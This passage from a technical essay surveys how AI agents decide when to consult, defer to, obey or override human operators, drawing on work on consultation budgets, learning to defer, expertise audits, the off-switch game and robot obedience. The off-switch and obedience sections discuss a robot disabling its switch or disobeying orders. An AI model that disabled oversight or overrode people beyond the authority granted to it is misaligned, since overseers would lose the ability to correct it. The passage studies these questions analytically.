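The cap on consultation is linear, but the other two constraints each set two fractions equal, with unknown frequencies in the numerators and denominators. Multiplying out the denominators gives products of unknowns, which aren't allowed in a linear program.

The products can also destroy convexity, the property that the average of two permissible plans is permissible too. Suppose that under one plan the agent acts autonomously only when the physician intends no drug, and then always gives the drug. Under another, it acts autonomously only when she intends the drug, and then always withholds it. Each plan assigns the same treatment to every patient the agent handles autonomously, so both satisfy the ban on using x′ in that mode. But averaging their visit frequencies produces a plan under which the agent acts autonomously on both kinds of patient and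 gives each the opposite of what the physician intends, which requires using x′. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore use polynomial optimization, a harder kind of problem for which good approximate methods exist.

Both of the plans in this example peek. In an MDPUC, the ban on peeking makes an ordinary linear program possible after all, a simplification that Zhang and Bareinboim don't use. The hidden factor is new at every step, so the operator's intentions have the same known frequencies P(x′ | s) in a given state however the agent got there. In the medical simulation, she intends the drug half of the time at each level. The ban on peeking then means that half of the consultations at each level must concern patients for whom she intends the drug. Likewise, the ban on using x′ in autonomous mode means that

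φ(s, x′, x, 0) = P(x′ | s) · Σ φ(s, x′, x, 0),

where the sum runs over the intentions. Since P(x′ | s) is a known number, both constraints are linear. The products are unavoidable only if the mixture of intentions in a state depends on how the agent reached it.

### The budget experiment

Zhang and Bareinboim computed hybrid policies for the medical simulation with several budgets. The table's last column gives each policy's improvement over the experimental agent as a share of the counterfactual agent's improvement.

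| Budget δ | Time spent consulting | Cumulative reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (experimental agent) | 0% | 12,162 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 13,023 | 11% |
| 0.5 | about 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 88% | 18,736 | 88% |
| No limit (counterfactual agent) | 100% | 19,650 | 100% |

The agent with a 10% budget consulted the operator 12% of the time, and the agent with a 30% budget did so 34% of the time. The agent with a 90% budget left some of it unused, even though every further question would have helped. These differences may come from the approximate solver. In the 2026 stockroom version of the experiment, Bareinboim and colleagues solved a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose solution may not satisfy the original constraints exactly.

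The gain is nearly proportional to the time spent consulting because a consultation is worth about the same at every visit. The agent could therefore do almost as well by choosing at random when to ask. Likewise, in the stockroom, an agent that asks on a random tenth of days makes a profit on 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 82% = 82.8% of days, a tenth of the way from 82% to 90%.

A small consultation budget helps much more if some states need advice more than others and the agent can recognize them. Suppose a consultation improves the result by 0.60 at a tenth of visits and by 0.02 at the rest. Consulting at every visit would then gain an average of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.078 per visit. Consulting only at the important tenth would gain 0.060, or 77% of that, and raising the budget to 50% of visits would increase this only to 87%. If the agent can't recognize the important visits, a 10% budget brings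 only 10% of the gain. The simulation shows that the method can enforce a budget approximately, but it was a poor test of whether the agent can find the right moments to ask.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, prove how to choose which cases to ask an expert about when the software makes one-off predictions, such as diagnoses from X-rays, and can ask about only a limited share of them. The software calculates how much it expects an expert's input to reduce its error in each case, and asks about the cases with the largest expected reductions. If it can ask about 10% of cases, it asks when the expected reduction is above a threshold that only a tenth of cases exceed. In a sequence of decisions, this ranking may not be enough, because better treatment today can change how many difficult visits there are later. The program with visit frequencies accounts for this.

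### Handing over control

An agent can also involve the operator by letting her take over. In the 2016 model by Wray and colleagues, either the driver or the vehicle is in control at any time. The state records which one, and each action includes a request about who should have control next. The driver can drive on every road, but the vehicle can drive itself only on some, such as well-mapped ones. A planner chooses the route and the handovers together, so it can avoid a road that the vehicle can't handle if the driver may not be ready to take over in time.

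The model allows for failed handovers. Because the driver may be distracted, the vehicle sends her increasingly insistent messages while sensors monitor her. A separate POMDP chooses the messages based on the time remaining, the last message and an estimate of the driver's condition. If she doesn't respond, the vehicle pulls over. Wray and colleagues tested the planner on road data from ten cities and report that collaboration between driver and vehicle was beneficial.

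Handing over control makes sense here because the driver can do something the vehicle can't. It would be a mistake in the medical simulation, where the physician has useful information but uses it badly. Each time she takes over at a low-level visit, the loss is 0.30 of a healthy visit, which equals the gain from a consultation.

| Share of low-level visits involving the physician | Healthy if the agent consults her | Healthy if she takes control |
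|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 10% | 58% | 52% |
| 50% | 70% | 40% |
| 100% | 85% | 25% |

A planner that could only hand over control would correctly choose never to involve this physician, so nobody would find out how useful her intentions are. If she always intended the better treatment, she would succeed 85% of the time when in control, and handing over control would be as good as consulting her.

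Consultations, like handovers, can fail because the operator is inattentive. If the physician is attentive at only 80% of consultations and answers at random at the others, a consultation is worth 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 on average. The problem is worse in driving, because a driver who hasn't been watching the road can't have an informative intention about the next bend. If the car consults her at unpredictable moments, even only 10% of the time, she may have to watch the road all the time. The budget δ limits only how often the agent uses her intentions, and she may have to be attentive much more often than that. It may be better to consult her in long stretches, with advance warning.

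Planning researchers have combined asking the operator questions with handing over control. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues) computes a plan for when a robot should act, request a supervisor's attention or transfer control to her. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues) extends this line of work to systems that learn from human feedback how much autonomy they can handle in each situation.

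### Deferring to the operator's answer

Machine learning has a version of the handover called learning to defer. A model learns to pass a case to an expert when the expert is more likely to be right, and to make the prediction itself otherwise. If it defers, the expert's answer is the final decision. With the physician in the medical simulation, the model would learn never to defer, and its success rate at a low level would stay at 55%.

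Pugnana and colleagues show that deferring can also waste information when the expert is as good as the model. In their example, a patient has one of four equally likely diagnoses, numbered 0 to 3. The model receives the patient's vital signs, which show whether the number is even or odd. The doctor hears the patient's history, which shows whether the number is in the lower pair (0 or 1) or the upper pair (2 or 3). Each can only narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so each is right half the time, and so is a system that chooses between their answers. A system that combines the vital signs with the history is always right.

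The doctor wouldn't even have to report the history. If the vital signs indicate an even number and she wrongly answers "1", the software can infer that she has ruled out 2 and 3. That is the only information it was missing, so the diagnosis must be 0.

Pugnana and colleagues propose "learning to ask", which trains one model to work alone, a second to use the expert's input, and a rule for choosing between them. They tested it on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each labelled by at least three physicians. Their simulated expert judges whether a patient is healthy by drawing at random from the physicians' labels. When learning to ask received only this judgement, it did no better than learning to defer. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, it was up to about 5% more accurate, with the largest gain when it consulted the expert on 90% of the images.

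The second comparison gives learning to ask an advantage, because that system received a summary of several physicians' opinions while the deferring system received a single verdict. The improvement may therefore come partly from having more experts. The learning-to-ask system also had to ask about at least 95% of the images before it outperformed both the expert and the software working alone, so this experiment offers little evidence that small query budgets are enough.

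How the models are trained matters most when the system rarely consults the expert. In one version, Pugnana and colleagues first trained the model that uses the expert's input, with no penalty for consulting the expert. The system then relied on that model too much, and the model that works alone learned poorly. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per consultation during training raised accuracy by up to about 16%, with the largest improvement when the system consulted the expert on only 10% of the images.

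### Learning when to ask

All these rules need an estimate of what an answer is worth, which the agent can get only by asking. This is a problem when the expert is inaccurate. If the agent starts by following the physician, its success rate at a low level falls from 55% to 25% whenever it asks. Judging by these results, it would stop asking before it learned to do the opposite of what she says.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study this problem for forecasts. Their software has its own forecast and can pay for an expert's, which it then corrects. Suppose the software predicts temperatures with an average squared error of 4, while the expert's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a random error of variance 1. Her average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, so her uncorrected forecast isn't worth buying at any price. Once the software has learned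 to subtract 3 degrees, the error falls to 1, and her forecast is worth buying for any fee below 3.

The software learns the correction as a polynomial function of the difference between the two forecasts. It also calculates a limit on how much of its past error could be due to not having finished learning the correction. If an expert's forecasts might still be worth the fee once corrected, the software keeps buying them. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost of learning grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average cost per round approaches the best achievable. On four test data sets, the method cost less, including fees, than seven alternatives that used the expert's answers unchanged.

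Those seven alternatives couldn't correct the expert, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from better decisions about when to ask. Montreuil and colleagues examined that separately by having different methods learn corrections in the same way. Forecasting is also easier than treatment in one respect, because the software receives tomorrow's temperature whatever it predicted and can then calculate how well any correction would have done. A physician's software gets only the result of the treatment the patient received, so it also has to experiment with treatments.

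Other methods have the agent ask for help when it is struggling, mostly during training. *When and What to Teach* (2026) traces this approach from DAgger, which assumes unlimited access to an expert, to SafeDAgger, which queries the expert only when it predicts that the agent will deviate from the expert's behavior, and ThriftyDAgger, which aims for a set number of interventions. The paper's own method, for software agents that use websites, estimates from past outcomes whether a teacher could resolve the current failure. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead lets the agent ask when its learning slows or reverses.

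Uncertainty and slow progress are unreliable signs that a consultation would help. In the clinic, the software is very unsure whether a patient will recover, since treatment 0 cures only 40% of patients, but the doctor's answer can't lead it to a better treatment. An agent's learning slows down both when it has reached the best possible policy and when it lacks information that only the operator has. An estimate of whether the operator could help tracks the value of a consultation more closely, because it depends on what the answer would change.

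Consulting experts is also a burden before the system goes into service, because designers need their answers to train it. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that software can learn to defer well from substantially fewer expert answers. When there are several experts, the software may also choose what each of them sees. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system that selects both an expert and the information to buy for that expert, such as a further test result, with a fee for each.

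The value of consulting the operator can change after the agent has learned it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a neural network that learns how an expert's accuracy usually varies over time and factors this into its decision whether to defer. In three comparisons, it outperformed ordinary deferral by 0.87 to 2.96 points without feedback on whether the expert's recent answers were right. Such feedback added at most 0.36 points when the expert followed the usual pattern. It helped more when her accuracy dropped unexpectedly, adding up to 0.58 points for one expert.

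The software got this feedback only for cases it had deferred, so an agent that asks less often takes longer to detect that the expert's answers have changed. In the medical simulation, an agent that always asks needs about 140 low-level visits to detect that the physician has begun to invert a tenth of her answers, while an agent that asks a tenth of the time needs about 1,400. A designer can shorten the delay by reserving part of the budget for periods of frequent questions, when the agent checks whether the operator's answers still predict the same outcomes.

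## When to follow, override or ignore the operator

Before setting a consultation budget, a designer needs to know whether the operator's intended actions add information to what the agent already observes. If they do, and the agent has two actions in a given state, the decision rule is to follow the operator if her intended action is always better, override her by taking the other action if hers is always worse, and ignore her if the same action is better whatever she intends.

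### A test for ignoring the operator

The agent can stop asking what the operator intended if, for every state s and executed action x, the outcomes were equally good whatever she intended, because her intention then can't improve the decision. In a sequence of decisions, her intention must also not help predict the next state, given s and x. If the outcomes for some s and x differed with her intention, it carries information, although it may not change which action is best.

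Ordinary records don't allow this comparison, because in them the executed action is always the intended one. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, avoid the problem by studying predictions, where the expert's judgement doesn't affect the outcome. They ask whether a doctor's judgement still helps to predict what happens to a patient once we know everything the software knows. Their test has four steps:

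1. Pair patients whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the doctor's errors.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctor's two judgements, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets with fewer errors than the real one (a coin settles ties).

If the doctor uses only the recorded features, swapping her judgements between patients with the same features makes no difference, so the real data should look like the shuffled data. If the real data contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled sets, she must be able to distinguish patients who have the same recorded features.

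Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to admit these patients or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days.

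| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is at least as accurate as the doctors, but the test gives very strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score leaves out. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' two decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. If the doctors had no extra information, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion trials.

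The amount of information is much less impressive. Randomly swapping the doctors' judgements among these 2,000 patients would produce about 40 more errors, an increase of 2 percentage points. The doctors may know more than this, because admitting nearly everybody reveals little of what they think about each patient.

The real doctors were right only 55% of the time, but the software could still learn something from them. It would learn nothing from a doctor who admitted exactly the patients with a score above 7, even though she would be right 79% of the time.

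Failing to find extra information is weak evidence that there is none. The p-value was 0.061 with 100 pairs, which many researchers would treat as a negative result, but it was 0.003 with 250 pairs.

Alur and colleagues also use the test only to detect unusually few errors, so it would miss an operator who is always wrong, like the gamblers in the casino. Her real record would contain more errors than almost any shuffled one. A designer can correct this by treating unusually many errors as evidence too.

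A positive result doesn't always mean the agent needs the operator. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If the doctors' extra information is mostly facts like this, it may be cheaper to add a question to the patient's form than to consult a doctor every time.

The decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient who has gone home can't have an urgent procedure in hospital, so admission could make that outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much reduced because a different specialist decides on procedures and the study also counts readmissions.

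With data from counterfactual randomization, the designer can use the same shuffling for treatments that do affect the outcome, by shuffling the physician's intentions among visits with the same state and executed treatment. In the medical simulation, a given treatment succeeds so much more often when it goes against the physician's intention that a few dozen visits would be enough to detect the difference.

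### Using the operator's judgement selectively

Pairing becomes impractical when the software has many measurements, because hardly any two patients match. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore sort patients into larger groups. They choose a class of models and call a group indistinguishable if no model in the class can tell its members' outcomes apart, beyond a small tolerance α. Within each group, they predict the outcome from the expert's judgement alone, using linear regression. They prove that

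error using the expert + 4 · Cov(Y, x′)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α.

The errors are average squared errors within the group, and the covariance Cov(Y, x′) measures how closely the outcome and the expert's judgement vary together.

Suppose half of a group is ill, and a doctor calls half of the group ill and is right 80% of the time. The covariance between her calls and the illness is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Without her calls, the software can only predict a 50% chance of illness for everybody, and its average squared error is 0.25. With them, it can predict 80% for those she calls ill and 20% for the others, which lowers the error to 0.16. The improvement is 0.09, or 4 × 0.15². If the doctor is right only 20% of the time, the covariance is −0.15 and the improvement is the same, because the regression line then slopes downwards.

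They tried this on chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight models from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Over all 500 images, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models reported atelectasis on 148 of the images. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had it and 42 didn't.

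| Who judges the 148 images | Correctly detected (of 106) | Correctly cleared (of 42) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model on these images. They measure performance by a correlation, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. By the number of correct answers, two radiologists were ahead by one image and the third was behind. The radiologists' judgements are still informative. The patient has atelectasis 79% of the time when radiologist 1 reports it and 49% of the time when she doesn't. Whether a hospital should act on this depends on how much worse it considers a missed case than a false alarm.

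The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so no hidden factor explains their advantage. They noticed something in the images that these eight models did not detect, and a better model might detect it too. Designers therefore need to repeat such tests whenever the software improves.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returned to the patients with bleeding and sorted them into seven groups by risk. In a test on 724 patients, adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

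Alur and colleagues also looked at policies that, for each group, admit everybody, send everybody home or leave the decision to the doctor. One policy leaves only one group to the doctor and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of patients who don't need admission, compared with 77.0% for the doctors, but finds only 97.4% of those who do, compared with 99.7%. In a thousand patients, of whom about 420 need admission, this would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions and miss about 10 more serious cases. They warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use, since under guidelines such rules should find at least 99% of serious cases.

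### Deferring when the goal is uncertain

In the medical examples, everybody agrees on what a good outcome is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead considers a robot that tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which chance selects the value of the action and only the human sees that value.

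Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −8 to the operator, with equal probability. If the robot acts without waiting for her, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The robot therefore has a reason to let her decide whether to switch it off, even though it expects the action to be good on average.

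If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e.

This is better than acting as long as e is below 4/9, or about 44%.

A counterfactual agent that knew e could also reverse her decision:

| How often she is wrong | Act regardless | Let her decide | Use her decision as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
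| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | −3.1 | 4.1 |

The last column is never worse than the others, but if only the operator knows what the outcomes are worth, the robot can't learn e from experience, and neither can the drone's software.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the operator makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, she lets an action of value U go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 4, she would block the good action 8% of the time and allow the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting for her decision would be worth about 4.1.

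If she switched the robot off at random, as a lightning strike might, the robot would never gain by waiting.

The robot also has less reason to wait when it is more certain. Suppose it is 95% confident that the action is worth +10 rather than −8. The expected value is 9.1 for acting now and 9.5 − 9.9e for waiting, where e is the operator's error rate, so the robot should wait only if the operator is wrong less than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's decisions would be unreliable.

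A designer can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure, because the robot then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In simulations, the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model covers only one decision, and the human is the only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

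### Obedience and a wrong model of what people want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should sometimes disobey. In their model, a person gives an order at every step, and the robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far. They prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that simply obeys, and does better unless she always gives the best order. The gain is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes, but the robot takes longer to achieve it because their orders are less reliable evidence.

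Suppose a woman orders tea from a robot on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest. If she always wants tea and sometimes presses the wrong button, a robot that always brings tea is right every morning, while an obedient robot is right on 80% of them. If she wants coffee on the mornings she orders it, the obedient robot is right every time and the one that always brings tea is right 80% of the time. Her orders are the same in both cases, so the robot can tell the cases apart only if its model includes whatever makes her want coffee, such as a bad night's sleep.

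Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models omit features that matter. Such a robot obeys less than it should, and it can do worse than if it had obeyed every order. A robot whose model contains extra features that don't matter obeys more than necessary but still does better than one that always obeys. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

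They also propose a way to detect missing features. Suppose the robot can put zero, one or two spoonfuls of sugar in the tea, and its model assumes that the operator either always prefers more sugar or always prefers less. If she orders one spoonful, no preference in the model explains it, and a robot that relied on the model would bring her zero or two. Their robot instead obeys its first several orders (ten in the simulations) and checks whether its model could explain each of them. If too many can't be explained, it keeps obeying.

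In theory, a robot best estimates the operator's preferences by using all its prior knowledge about them, but it may then choose wrongly if it misjudges how often she makes mistakes. Picking the preferences under which her orders are most probable is sometimes safer, because the robot then makes the same choices whatever error rate it assumes. Both methods, like goal inference from a joystick, fail with people who usually choose the worse option.

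The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The robot in the off-switch game gains by deferring because it is unsure and the human is usually right, while the robot in the obedience model gains by disobeying because it has learned enough to recognize the human's mistakes. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots "err on the side of obedience" for now, because the robots' models of people will almost certainly be wrong.

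### What happens when people and software work together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and software together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations often fell short in decision tasks but showed potential in creative ones, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the research took place. They also did better when people alone outperformed the software. When people were weaker than the software, giving them the final decision made the results worse, according to *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024).

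In most of these experiments, the software gives advice and a person decides, the reverse of their roles with the counterfactual agent. Letting the person decide can produce worse results than using the software alone. Suppose the software answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the person answers 60% correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 44% of questions. If she accepts the software's answer in a random half of these cases, she is right 70% of the time, better than she would do alone but worse than the software. An agent with the final say could keep its own answer and be right 80% of the time.

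The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against assuming that people will make good use of a machine's advice, but it doesn't show how well a machine can use a human's intentions. The later studies by Alur and colleagues and by Pugnana and colleagues are closer to that question and found small or uncertain gains. They combined human judgements with software after the fact, so no doctor had to work with a system that overruled her.

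Software is also harder to design when users decide whether to accept its advice. In an example from Alur and colleagues, one physician ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The first physician needs the score that works best for patients with normal blood pressure, while the second needs the one that works best for patients under 65. If physicians use reasonably simple rules to decide when to ignore the score, a designer can build one score that is nearly optimal for all of them. This guarantee becomes useless for a physician who ignores almost every recommendation.

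### Evidence and authority

A physician's intended action can be both evidence about the patient and an instruction the agent must obey. How much it should affect the agent's forecast is a statistical question, but whether the agent may act against it depends on the authority the hospital has given her. For example, a hospital could let the agent treat her intended action as weak evidence and still forbid it to give a drug she has vetoed.

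The physician states her intended action before she sees the agent's choice and vetoes the choice afterwards. Seeing the drug's name may remind her that the patient is allergic to it. Her veto then contains information that her intended action didn't, so the agent should record the two separately.

The robot in the off-switch game waits only because it expects waiting to produce a better result, and it stops waiting once it is confident enough. Designers who want the off switch to work even then have to make it binding, which leads to a worse result when the robot is right.

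Suppose the robot is 95% confident and the human is wrong 10% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, the binding switch, which makes it wait, lowers the expected value by about 0.6, from 9.1 to about 8.5. If the two outcomes are really equally likely, the switch raises the expected value by 3.1, from 1 to 4.1. The switch is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 16% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way.

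The best argument for giving operators a right to override is that they sometimes catch errors the agent can't detect in itself. This holds even if the operator is no better than the agent on average. But only the appropriate person should have this right. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

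The medical simulation provides the best argument against giving the operator an unlimited veto. If the physician vetoed every treatment she disagreed with, her patients would get exactly what she would have prescribed without the agent. Such a veto cancels the benefit of an agent that helps by reversing its operator's decisions.

A hospital could reduce this conflict by allowing a veto only when the physician can name a specific danger, such as an allergy, and not merely because she would have chosen differently. If a justified veto prevents ten times as much harm as an unjustified one causes, the right to veto is worthwhile when more than one veto in eleven is justified. It would be hard to check whether this is true, because nobody observes what the blocked treatment would have done. A hospital could find out by carrying out a random share of the vetoed treatments, but few hospitals would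 knowingly expose patients to a danger that their doctor had named.

### Responsibility for reversing a doctor

A doctor who prescribes a drug can be asked to explain her decision. But if the agent does the opposite of what she intended, she can't reasonably answer for the treatment. Responsibility then falls more naturally on the people who chose the rule and approved its use, such as the hospital's managers and the software's designers.

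In the medical simulation, 15 of every 100 low-level patients whom the agent treats against the physician's intention are unhealthy afterwards. The physician's intended treatment might have helped all 15 of them or none, and no experiment can settle how many it would have helped. The hospital can therefore show that the rule is good for patients in general, but it cannot tell a patient who is still ill whether her doctor's treatment would have worked.

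The agent would also have trouble explaining the decision. It can predict that patients like this one do better when it reverses the physician, but it can't identify that the reason has to do with mood and money. Alur and colleagues caution that human decision makers can be critical for interpretability and accountability, even where a statistical test suggests that the software doesn't need them. Simply requiring the physician to approve each reversal wouldn't solve the problem. If she has no practical way to refuse, her signature makes her appear responsible for a decision she didn't control.

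### Intentions that reveal withheld information

In the medical simulation, the hospital withholds patients' mood and socioeconomic status from the software for privacy reasons, but the physician's intended prescription partly reveals them. The prescription and the corticosteroid level together show whether a patient belongs to the half who are either wealthy and in a good mood or poor and in a bad mood.

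With the probabilities used by Zhang and Bareinboim, this alone reveals nothing about whether the patient is poor, because each half of the patients contains as many poor ones as wealthy ones. But anyone who also knows the patient's mood can work out her financial situation exactly. And if 80% of patients were in a good mood instead of 50%, a patient whom the intention placed in the other half would have an 80% chance of being poor. A hospital that withholds an attribute from the software should therefore treat the operator's intentions as data about that attribute.

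Whether the agent should be allowed to use such intentions is harder to decide. A strict rule against basing treatment on wealth would seem to forbid it, since the agent gives wealthy and poor patients in the same mood different treatments. But ignoring the intentions doesn't make the results fairer in this case:

| Treatment of patients with a low level | Wealthy patients healthy | Poor patients healthy |
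|---|---|---|
| Drug for everyone | 60% | 50% |
| No drug for anyone | 50% | 60% |
| Opposite of what the physician intends | 85% | 85% |

Giving everybody the same treatment favours one group by 10 percentage points, while using the physician's intentions gives both groups the same, much better result. This depends on having enough of the drug for everyone who needs it. If an agent instead had to distribute a few intensive care beds to the patients who would benefit most, and poor patients tended to benefit less because they were sicker, the agent could learn from the doctors' intentions who was poor and give them fewer beds.

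An auditor can check for this kind of leak by running the shuffling test with the protected attribute in place of the outcome. She pairs patients who look the same to the software, swaps the physician's intentions at random, and sees whether the link between intention and poverty weakens. This requires access to the attribute the hospital is withholding from the agent.
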